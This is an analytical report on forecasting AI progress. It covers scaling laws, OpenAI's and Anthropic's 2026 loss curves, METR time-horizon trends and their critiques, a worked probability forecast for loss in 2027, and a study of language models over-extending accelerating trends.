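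Synthetic text, written by AI models, could increase the supply of training data. Patel and Han say that laboratories use it widely, but they didn't test how well it replaces human writing.

Electricity and chips seemed less limiting than data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by 2030 there would be enough power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, and enough chips for one of about 9 × 10²⁹. Both are well above what 300 trillion tokens could support at the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. These supply forecasts are two years old, so they could be off by a lot.

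Money becomes a limit because the exponent is so small. Each halving of the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute, so two halvings take 4,096 times as much. If prices and methods stayed the same, halving the loss of a $1 billion training run twice would take a run costing about $4.1 trillion. Cheaper chips and more compute-efficient methods reduce that cost.

### How much came from data, and how much from models?

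To measure the gains from better methods, Patel and Han separated model recipes from training text, which usually improve together. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe, which covers the model's design and training settings, and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections ranged from web pages recommended by Reddit users to large web crawls filtered by trained classifiers. Patel and Han then trained models by pairing recipes and collections from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations.

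The researchers couldn't compare losses fairly because the training texts differed, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding separate effects for data and recipe explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is a factor of 44, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 88 per cent a year for six years. Data account for about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale.

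These models were very small, and Chinchilla used about 59,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han think that data quality may matter less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text. They also argue that better recipes mainly helped by making large training runs possible, through preventing numerical failures and saving memory, and a small-scale test can't detect that benefit. The choice of tests may also favour data, since a filter that selects informative pages could raise quiz scores more than it improves prediction of ordinary text.

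The experiment also gives little evidence about the effects of a text shortage. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 collection had about 9 billion. The gain therefore came mostly from choosing better text. Patel and Han point out that there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text by selecting from it, so this source of progress could run out, as Moore's "cleverness" did in 1975.

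### Better recipes can hide or mimic a bend

If a recipe makes compute g times as effective, reducible loss falls from c·C^(−1/6) to c·(g·C)^(−1/6), where C is compute and c is a constant. On logarithmic axes, the line moves down but keeps its slope. If the 44-fold gain applied to loss, it would cut reducible loss by 47 per cent at the same compute.

However, most charts of AI progress show each year's best model, trained with that year's methods, so each point lies on a different recipe's scaling line. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and better methods make each operation 1.88 times as effective, the yearly rate that a 44-fold gain implies.

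| | Slope for a fixed recipe | Gain from methods per year | Slope on a chart of the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 0.167 | 1.88-fold | 0.24 |
| Methods stop improving | 0.167 | None | 0.167 |
| Methods improve twice as fast on a logarithmic scale | 0.167 | 3.53-fold | 0.32 |
| The law bends, but methods speed up | 0.127 | 3.53-fold | 0.24 |

The chart shows a bend in the second and third rows, although the law for any given recipe hasn't changed, and no bend in the last row, where the law has become a quarter shallower.

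A developer can tell these cases apart by training several sizes of model with the same recipe and source of text, then repeating this with a newer recipe. If the two lines are parallel on a log-log plot, the new recipe has shifted the curve without changing its exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* predicts this result for most changes, and cites Muon, a newer training method that gives a constant speed-up with a similar exponent. But Maloney and colleagues cite experiments in which careful pruning of the training data made loss fall exponentially instead of as a power law, so better data could change the slope of the line as well as its height.

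## AI progress by date: loss, ability and the acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each one as a base model, after it had learned to predict text but before any reinforcement learning. The company measured every model's loss on the same files from its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Because the record compares successive models, a bend in it could come from more compute, better methods or a change in the scaling law itself.

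### Three flat years and a steep one

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values in the post, and Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) gives the same figures for the three models in the table. The last column is e^(−loss), a kind of average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
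|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's newest internal model out of their two-line fit. The first line implies a total fall of about 0.07 between late 2022 and the break in February 2026, and the second implies a fall of about 0.12 over the following nine months.

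But the first line describes the early years poorly. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released a few months apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. So the slope of 0.022 a year averages one early drop and a long plateau, and the factor of seven comes from dividing by that small and rather arbitrary number. METR gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

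OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, in early 2025. Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out about a year later. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's regular models down to a level the company had already reached with a bigger one, so a chart of record lows would bend less sharply than a chart of every model.

Still, loss fell a long way in 2026, and forecasts depend on whether it keeps falling that fast. From 0.76, loss would reach the middle of Pachocki's next range in about five months at the new slope, compared with about three years at the old one.

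Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that METR, after seeing it, concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different data, so the values themselves can't be compared.

### How the line can bend while the law holds

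The next table shows a hypothetical developer whose loss follows the same law throughout, 0.5 + 0.4·C^(−1/6). Here C is effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the developer's methods use them. It grows by 40 per cent a year for three years and then 12-fold in one year.

| Year | Effective compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.878 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.858 |
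| 3 | 2.7 | 0.838 |
| 4 | 33 | 0.723 |

Loss falls by about 0.02 a year and then by 0.115 a year, nearly six times as fast. The plot of loss against date therefore has an obvious kink, but all five points lie on one curve when loss is plotted against effective compute.

The increase in effective compute that OpenAI's record would require depends heavily on the irreducible loss of the test files, which nobody outside the company can estimate well. The table gives the increase needed to go from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 if the exponent is 1/6.

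| Assumed floor | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 15-fold |
| 0.6 | 53-fold |

Even the largest of these is small for a period of more than three years in which the industry's biggest training runs grew several-fold a year. By this calculation, the plateau before 2026 is harder to explain than the steep fall that year.

### A backlog released all at once

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains both the plateau and the fall. By this account, OpenAI tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Meanwhile, its researchers kept finding improvements and its data centres kept growing. Around March 2026 OpenAI solved the problem and could use the improvements and the larger data centres together. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from that month, code-named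 Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together.

gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months, so OpenAI plausibly had time for a few overlapping runs, each bigger than the last.

The 12-fold jump in the invented example is also plausible in size, because it requires only two increases that would be unremarkable for a leading laboratory. If methods make each operation 1.88 times as effective every year, as Patel and Han's small-scale experiments imply, a two-year backlog of methods would make each operation about 3.5 times as effective. A run with 3.4 times as many operations would then account for the rest of the jump.

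Anthropic provides a rough control. If OpenAI's failed runs caused the bend in its curve, a company without that history should have a steadier curve before 2026 and a weaker bend afterwards. METR saw both in Anthropic's data. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss began falling faster at all. GPT-4.5 is also evidence against the failed-run explanation, because OpenAI had completed at least this one larger run by early 2025.

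gw calls the backlog "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out of the report. That seems fair. It needs no new cause, and it makes a prediction that could fail: once OpenAI has used up the stored improvements, loss should fall more slowly again, at a pace set by the ordinary growth of compute and methods.

### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

The more dramatic explanation is that AI systems now do enough of the research to make methods improve faster. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which is based on Anthropic's internal data. According to the summary in Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), progress at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast without faster growth in training compute, and METR guessed that AI was the main reason.

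It is hard to know how much weight to put on this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The measure of progress was Anthropic's internal version of an ability index, not loss.

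Outsiders have read the same chart differently. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits it quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's ability scores sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's later acceleration could then have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning, taking effect a year or more later.

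If METR is right that AI doubled the speed of research, that would still be far too little to explain how fast OpenAI's loss fell. When compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve 1.88-fold, most of the growth in effective compute comes from hardware. Doubling the pace of methods, to 3.53-fold a year, therefore makes reducible loss fall only about 31 per cent faster. To make it fall seven times as fast, methods would have to improve about 20 times as fast as before. Even if OpenAI's pretraining compute had not been growing before 2026, so that methods were the only source of progress, they would still have to improve seven times as fast.

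The dates don't fit well either. A model released in early 2026 started training months earlier and used methods that researchers had developed before that, with much weaker AI tools. Pachocki also places the big effect in the future, and thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. AI assistance may have steepened the later part of the curve, but it probably didn't cause a kink in February.

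Large gains in efficiency don't necessarily require AI researchers. The start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it matched the loss of a leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with about a fiftieth of the compute. If training recipes can differ that much at the same time, a company's loss can fall steeply when it switches from a poor recipe to a good one, even if research hasn't sped up.

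### Could the measurement be at fault?

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces called tokens, divides the test files. Suppose a model's total loss on some code is 9,100 over 10,000 tokens, an average of 0.91. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 9,500 tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has a loss of 0.96, because the same total is divided by fewer tokens.

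OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the newer tokenizer splits code into fewer pieces, the change would have hidden some real progress and made the plateau look too flat. It could not have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, in the opposite direction. To account for the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.76, the new tokenizer would have to split the same code into 20 per cent more pieces. The usual remedy is to divide the total error by the number of bytes in the files, because the byte count doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

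OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. This makes every score less reliable, but all the models were tested on the same files, so an unusually easy or hard file affects them all. Random error of this kind would scatter the points rather than produce a steady fall over several models.

A change in the training data is a more serious worry. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because recent models train on more code. Their loss on code could then fall quickly while their predictions of other text improved much less. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026) provides indirect evidence against this. He measured the loss of open models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three losses were strongly correlated.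 But open models may not share OpenAI's training mix, and he didn't test whether their loss fell faster in 2026.

Anthropic's curve is also evidence that the acceleration is not purely an artefact, since a different company measuring different data found some acceleration too. Mowshowitz doubts the artefact theory, and he is probably right that progress sped up, but the exact factor is less certain.

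### Data that would decide between them

The most useful missing number is the training compute of each model on the chart. With it, anyone could draw the plot that Raschka asked for and see whether the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones or below it. If they lie below it, training methods have improved. Finding out when they improved would require more data, which OpenAI could produce by training a few small models with its recipe from each year, using the same amount of compute for each.

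| Explanation | Loss against compute | Small models trained with each year's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 2026 models lie on the old curve, further along | Little change from year to year |
| Backlog of methods | 2026 models lie below the old curve | Steady gains throughout 2023–26 |
| AI-assisted research | 2026 models lie further and further below it | Gains speed up from about late 2025 |
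| Tokenizer or test data | Depends on the measure | No kink in loss per byte on ordinary text |

A break in the scaling law itself would appear as a change of slope among models trained with the same recipe. OpenAI and Anthropic have published no data that would show this, so there is no verdict yet on the power law. The verdict of "changed slope" applies only to the trend over time.

### Time horizons: from seven months to 3.6

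Loss is an unfamiliar unit, and most forecasts are about what AI can do. METR's time horizon is meant to measure that ability in a familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts the same tasks. Its success rate usually falls as the human time rises, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to success against the logarithm of human time. The time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50 per cent.

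*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the measure, gave the seven-month doubling time. It also suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, though only six data points supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The suggestion turned out to be right, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

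The best model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure METR researcher David Rein discusses on the AXRP podcast (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours.

If the horizon had doubled every seven months from March 2025, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to 47 hours. The actual figure is closer to the faster projection on a logarithmic scale, and corresponds to a doubling every 4.2 months. The comparison is loose because METR measured the latest horizons on a new set of harder tasks, which it needed because the best models could do nearly everything in the old set. In other fields, switching to a new measure has sometimes hidden a break, but here the new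 tasks were necessary to see whether the trend continued.

### What the critics dispute

Many objections concern the times people took to complete the tasks. METR takes a task's length as the average time of successful attempts and treats it as exactly known, although few people attempted each task and nobody completed some of the longest ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with this uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

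The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by only about four months.

An error that grows with task length is a bigger problem. If METR recruited better people for harder tasks, they would finish those tasks faster than the people timed on the easy tasks would have. The hard tasks would then look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate the growth in horizons. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

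Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble work inside companies, where employees know the code, the customers and earlier decisions. In a small test in METR's 2025 paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve real problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The horizon is closer to the contractors' time. If the same ratio applied to today's longest tasks, 27 hours of contractor time would be 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work for an experienced employee. At the current pace, that would put AI about 8 to 15 months behind where the headline figure seems to place it.

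Companies also usually need a success rate above 50 per cent. In 2025 the tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time were only about a fifth as long as those they completed 50 per cent of the time. And METR's set includes only tasks with a clear, checkable result, which excludes much of what people do at work.

These are good reasons not to read "27 hours" as "three days of an employee's work", but much weaker reasons to doubt the acceleration. To cast doubt on that, the gap between test tasks and real ones would have to be widening, because a constant gap of any size doesn't change the doubling time.

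### One measure without an acceleration

Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in other measures of ability and found it in three of four, including its own Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. The exception was the coding test WeirdML V2, possibly because it limits attempts and tools. Recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on models that can work for a long time, run programs and correct their mistakes, so it would help less on a test that prevents them from doing so.

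If that is the reason, the acceleration is real but limited to certain conditions. Forecasters should use the faster line for AI agents that work for days, but have less reason to use it for quick answers without tools.

The three agreeing measures are also less independent than they seem. All of them draw on tests that researchers chose partly because models were making progress on them, and the same change in training raised all three. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to around when reasoning models appeared, but warns that within a few months developers used more reinforcement learning and let models use more computation and write out more reasoning before answering. The data can't show how much each change contributed.

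### Two breaks at different dates

The acceleration in ability began in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply in February 2026, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break, according to a METR note of 5 December that Techkoll summarizes. A forecaster would therefore have had to track both loss and ability to see both accelerations.

Reinforcement learning explains the first mismatch. Developers apply it after the stage at which they measure loss, so its gains can't appear in the base model's loss. Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in ability and almost no change in loss. In the clearest example, from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov gives Epoch AI's trend for the best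 models as 16.6 points a year, and at that rate the 22-point difference equals about 1.3 years of progress.

Ivanov estimated how much of the progress happened without any improvement in loss. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and its base model's loss. Together these explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The share was therefore about half (52 per cent, with a range of 35 to 75). The sample is small, and Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

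Even without reinforcement learning, the link between loss and performance on a given task can be weak, because loss averages over everything in the test files. Suppose one token in 200 is a hard decision, such as which of two variables to change, and the probability a model gives the right choice rises from 10 to 90 per cent. This could turn a model that is useless at programming into a good one. Average loss would fall by ln(9)/200, or about 0.011, which is half a year of progress at OpenAI's old slope and less than a month at the new one.

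Long tasks add another distortion. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes the task 90 per cent of the time. A small, smooth improvement in prediction can therefore produce a sudden rise in a test score, or none if the steps were already reliable.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks and found that a simple curve closely fitted the relationship between loss and performance in only 39 per cent of cases. On the other tasks, performance got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear pattern. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. The models were small by current standards, and some of the tasks were too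 hard for them, so the share of tasks with a close fit might be higher at the scale of GPT-6. Ivanov's much closer fit is consistent with this result because ECI combines many tests, and the irregularities of single tasks partly cancel out.

The second mismatch is harder to explain. If lower loss generally helps, the steep fall in loss in 2026 should have pushed ability above its trend. METR's December note proposes that models also differ in how well they use additional output, meaning the reasoning and intermediate work they write before answering. Models can write a lot when tested for ECI and METR's index, so their scores reflect both the base model and this skill. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from this skill until 2025 and more from the base model in 2026, with overall ability rising at about the same rate throughout. Similarly, computing power kept growing after clock speed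 stalled.

METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note, and more ordinary explanations are possible. For example, a few months of scores may be too short a record for a change-point test to detect a bend. But the hypothesis is testable. If it is right, ability scores measured with a small, fixed limit on output should have been nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and turned sharply upwards in 2026, when the loss turned down.

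## Making a forecast from base rates and warning signs

A forecaster could estimate what loss OpenAI's best base model will have on the company's fixed set of code on 31 December 2027, and how likely that loss is to be below 0.70, the top of the range in which Pachocki expects new transformative abilities. These questions are better than "Will OpenAI's loss keep falling quickly?", which is too vague to score.

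### Three futures for OpenAI's loss

The lowest loss OpenAI has stated in text is about 0.76. Mowshowitz notes that its chart also shows an unreleased model below GPT-6.2, so the true starting point may be slightly lower. To get from 0.76 to 0.70 in the roughly 1.1 years between late November 2026 and the end of 2027, loss has to fall by 0.055 a year, about a third of the 2026 rate and two and a half times the 2022–25 rate.

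The fast scenario assumes the 2026 rate continues, and the slow one assumes the old rate returns. The ordinary scenario falls between them and uses a scaling law instead of a straight line. It assumes a loss floor of 0.5, a compute exponent of 1/6, compute that grows fourfold a year, and methods that make each operation 1.88 times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows about 9.2-fold by the end of 2027, and the loss above the floor shrinks from 0.26 to 0.26 × 9.2^(−1/6), or about 0.18.

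| Future | Fall per year | Loss at end of 2027 | Growth in effective compute needed, if the floor is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.156 | 0.588 | More than 600-fold |
| Ordinary | 0.073 | 0.680 | 9-fold |
| Slow | 0.022 | 0.736 | 1.8-fold |

### Weighting them

The age rule gives the fast trend, which is nine months old, a 9/(9 + 13), or about 40 per cent, chance of lasting another 13 months. The hazard rate for technology trends, 0.028 a year, would give it 97 per cent, but the age rule suits it better because that rate comes from trends that had lasted at least six years. No evidence yet favours either of the other two futures over the other, so each gets 30 per cent.

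The warning signs justify moving 15 points from the fast future to the ordinary one. The fast future needs a huge increase in effective compute if the floor is 0.5, but would need only a 16-fold increase if the floor were 0.3. Its line would pass below a floor of 0.6. If gw is right that a backlog of improvements caused the 2026 fall, that source of progress is also running out.

Compute grows so little in the slow future that this outcome would probably require another failed attempt to scale up or a decision to stop. The forecast therefore moves 10 points from slow to ordinary.

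A decision to stop is a real possibility, though. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. A shared limit like the one Pachocki proposes, if set near 0.70, would stop the loss from falling right around the question's threshold. For that reason, 5 points move back to the slow future, leaving 25 per cent on fast, 50 on ordinary and 25 on slow.

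These weights are illustrative. The evidence supports the direction of each adjustment but says little about its size.

### The error band and the answer

Even if a forecaster picks the right scenario, the best model's loss won't fall exactly on the line. A three-month delay to a training run shifts the loss by 0.04 at the 2026 rate and by about 0.02 at the ordinary rate. Individual models also deviate from the line, as GPT-4.5 did when it matched a model released a year later. A standard error of 0.04 allows for both delays and these deviations.

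With a bell curve of that width, the chance of a loss below 0.70 is 99.7 per cent in the fast future, 69 per cent in the ordinary one and 18 per cent in the slow one. The overall chance is

0.25 × 0.997 + 0.50 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.64.

The original weights of 40, 30 and 30 give 66 per cent, so the warning signs hardly change the forecast for this question. This is because they moved weight towards the middle from both sides.

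The next table changes one assumption at a time. When one weight changes, the other two keep their proportions.

| Assumption changed | Chance of a loss below 0.70 |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Weight on the fast future 10% or 50%, instead of 25% | 57% or 76% |
| Weight on the slow future 10% or 50%, instead of 25% | 73% or 49% |
| Floor of 0.3 or 0.6 in the ordinary future, instead of 0.5 | 79% or 49% |
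| Compute doubles each year in the ordinary future, instead of quadrupling | 53% |
| Methods improve twice as fast in the ordinary future | 72% |
| Starting value of 0.74, instead of 0.76 | 74% |
| Standard error of 0.02 or 0.06, instead of 0.04 | 68% or 63% |
| Weight on the fast future 97%, from the hazard of long-lived trends | 98% |

The biggest mistake would be to treat a nine-month-old trend as if it had the record of Moore's law. The floor matters next most, and nobody knows where it is. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses that Pachocki concedes, and adds that close to the floor, small improvements in the number would correspond to large leaps. Giving floors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 equal weight leaves the answer at 64 per cent, but only because the errors on either side happen to cancel.

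### Which past cases resemble this one?

The forecast of an ordinary future assumes that neural scaling is a law between quantities, like Hall-Petch, which relates a metal's strength to its grain size. There is a good case for this. The relation between loss and compute has held over many orders of magnitude, OpenAI used it to predict GPT-4's loss from far smaller models, and the forecast only requires it to hold for less than one more order of magnitude of effective compute. Power laws that don't involve time have held over that much extra range about nine times in ten. But because the law doesn't include time, even a forecaster who trusts it completely has to guess how fast compute will grow and methods will improve.

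A technology cost trend may be the closer match, because OpenAI's chart shows a company's products by date, made with methods that keep changing. A failed training run or a backlog released all at once is the kind of lasting shock that Farmer and Lafond's model describes. Leaving out GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss fell by roughly 0.08, 0, 0 and 0.15 in the four years to November 2026. The average is 0.0575 and the typical shock about 0.07. Their basic formula then gives a central forecast of 0.70 for the end of 2027, with a standard error of

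0.07 × √(1.1 + 1.1²/4) = 0.083.

The chance of a loss below 0.70 is about even. This is a rough check, because it uses only four yearly changes and an error formula that was developed for costs.

The argument that AI progress has no useful precedent rests on two differences from disks and chips. AI systems may soon do much of the research that improves them, and the few companies involved are openly discussing when to stop. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do somewhat, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. Extrapolating from their answers put human-level AI a century or more away.

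For tasks beyond current AI, Erdil starts from the human brain. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and people had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ on AI by early 2025. Suppose the number needed to find an equally good algorithm is equally likely to be at any order of magnitude in between. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 orders, which gives a 16 to 20 per cent chance of finding one by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model. The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that each order of magnitude is equally likely, which is hard to defend.

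Applying the same method to loss spreads the probability evenly between no progress and the 2026 rate of progress. The table compares this method with the other two. For the power law, the range covers floors from 0.3 to 0.6, and the chance is an average over those floors.

| Treated as | Loss at end of 2027 | Chance below 0.70 | Loss at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law between quantities | 0.62 to 0.71 | 69% | 0.42 to 0.64 |
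| A technology cost trend | 0.70 | About 50% | 0.52, with a 95% range of 0.13 to 0.92 |
| A case without precedent | 0.59 to 0.76 | 65% | 0.12 to 0.76 |

Over 13 months, the choice changes the answer by about 20 points. By 2030, the cost trend is nearly useless because its range extends from below any likely floor on loss to a loss higher than GPT-4's. The law is the better guide that far ahead if the forecaster also forecasts its inputs.

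None of the three approaches predicts what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do. Pachocki says he doesn't know which abilities will appear in that range, and Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying of the existing chart that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

### Where forecasters part

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, AI speeds up AI research, overtakes the best human researchers during 2027 and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. If such a feedback loop occurs, today's steep trends should get steeper.

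Sceptics expect the curves to flatten. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed METR's finding that time horizons grow exponentially, but their position has become harder to defend. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, written when the longest horizon was 12 hours, the latest point seemed to invalidate one recent argument against exponential growth, although measurements that close to the limit of METR's tasks were very noisy. Horizons have since reached 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. Growth could still slow later, because the data so far could be the early part of an S-curve.

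One disagreement is about which trend to extend. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months gives about 350 hours at the end of 2027, or nearly nine working weeks, while the old doubling time of seven months gives about 100 hours. For OpenAI's loss, the equivalent choice is how much weight to give the fast future.

Another is whether AI now speeds up its own research. In a critique of the AI Futures Project's model, Popst argues that ability began accelerating at least 18 months before AI could help researchers with their code. That is strong evidence about what started the acceleration, but weaker evidence about 2027, because AI could help sustain a trend that something else started. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests, though not conclusively, that AI is now contributing. In the worked forecast, doubling the pace at which methods improve raises the chance from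 64 to 72 per cent. The effect is modest over one year, but a feedback loop would have longer to build up in a forecast for 2030.

They also disagree about whether inputs can keep growing. Popst suggests that the acceleration may be temporary, because developers are scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. A method that uses 1 per cent of a company's compute can grow a hundredfold before it takes up the whole supply. After that, it can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* made the same argument about reinforcement learning, and suggested that its growth could last little more than a year. Growth could slow in this way before reaching a physical limit. If total compute only doubled each year, the chance of a loss below 0.70 would drop to 53 per cent.

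### Common errors

Forecasters often think a scaling law has broken when growth in its input has only slowed. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls the headlines declaring that scaling was dead. But a scaling law doesn't predict how much compute OpenAI will choose to use. Epoch AI looked at compute itself, and expected it to start growing again with GPT-6 as new data centres opened. The loss on OpenAI's models then fell steeply in 2026. Anyone who had written off pretraining was badly wrong, though the loss data can't confirm that compute was the reason for the fall.

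If developers agree to limit pretraining alone, a forecaster who watches only loss could make the opposite mistake and conclude that progress has stopped. Kaplan warns that such a limit would push laboratories to scale up reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Loss would then flatten while ability kept rising.

Counting the same evidence twice makes a forecast look better supported than it is. Suppose that loss, Epoch AI's index and the time horizon each make continued fast progress twice as likely as a slowdown. Multiplying the odds as if the three measures were independent gives 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. If a single change in training moved all three, the combined odds are close to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The same applies to companies. As nostalgebraist points out, the separate accelerations at OpenAI and Anthropic don't make the industry four times as fast.

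Error bands are too narrow when they include the scatter around one line but leave out uncertainty about which line is right. Someone who extends the 2026 slope would be 99.7 per cent sure of a loss below 0.70, with a 95 per cent range of 0.51 to 0.67. Mixing the three futures widens the range, which then runs from about 0.54 to the present 0.76. The 2026 slope is itself uncertain, but its exact value makes little difference to this forecast. At the low end of METR's estimates, with loss falling four times as fast as before 2026, the loss would still reach 0.66.

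### Language models that extend the curve too far

People increasingly ask AI systems for forecasts, but the most capable systems can be the worst at anticipating breaks. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked up to 30 language models to forecast series that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. Each model gave five percentiles of its forecast distribution, from the 10th to the 90th. The score compared the whole distribution with the outcome, so an upper estimate that was far too high made the score much worse.

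In one experiment, models were given 60 steps of a simulated epidemic as unlabelled numbers and had to forecast up to 210 steps ahead. A public health intervention then made cases fall. More capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When growth was linear, with similar crashes, more capable models did better (+0.61). The failure was therefore caused by the combination of accelerating growth and a break, not by crashes alone.

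More capable models detected the growth and raised their 90th percentile to follow it, but barely changed their 10th percentile. They could still identify the possibility of a crash. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but still followed the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

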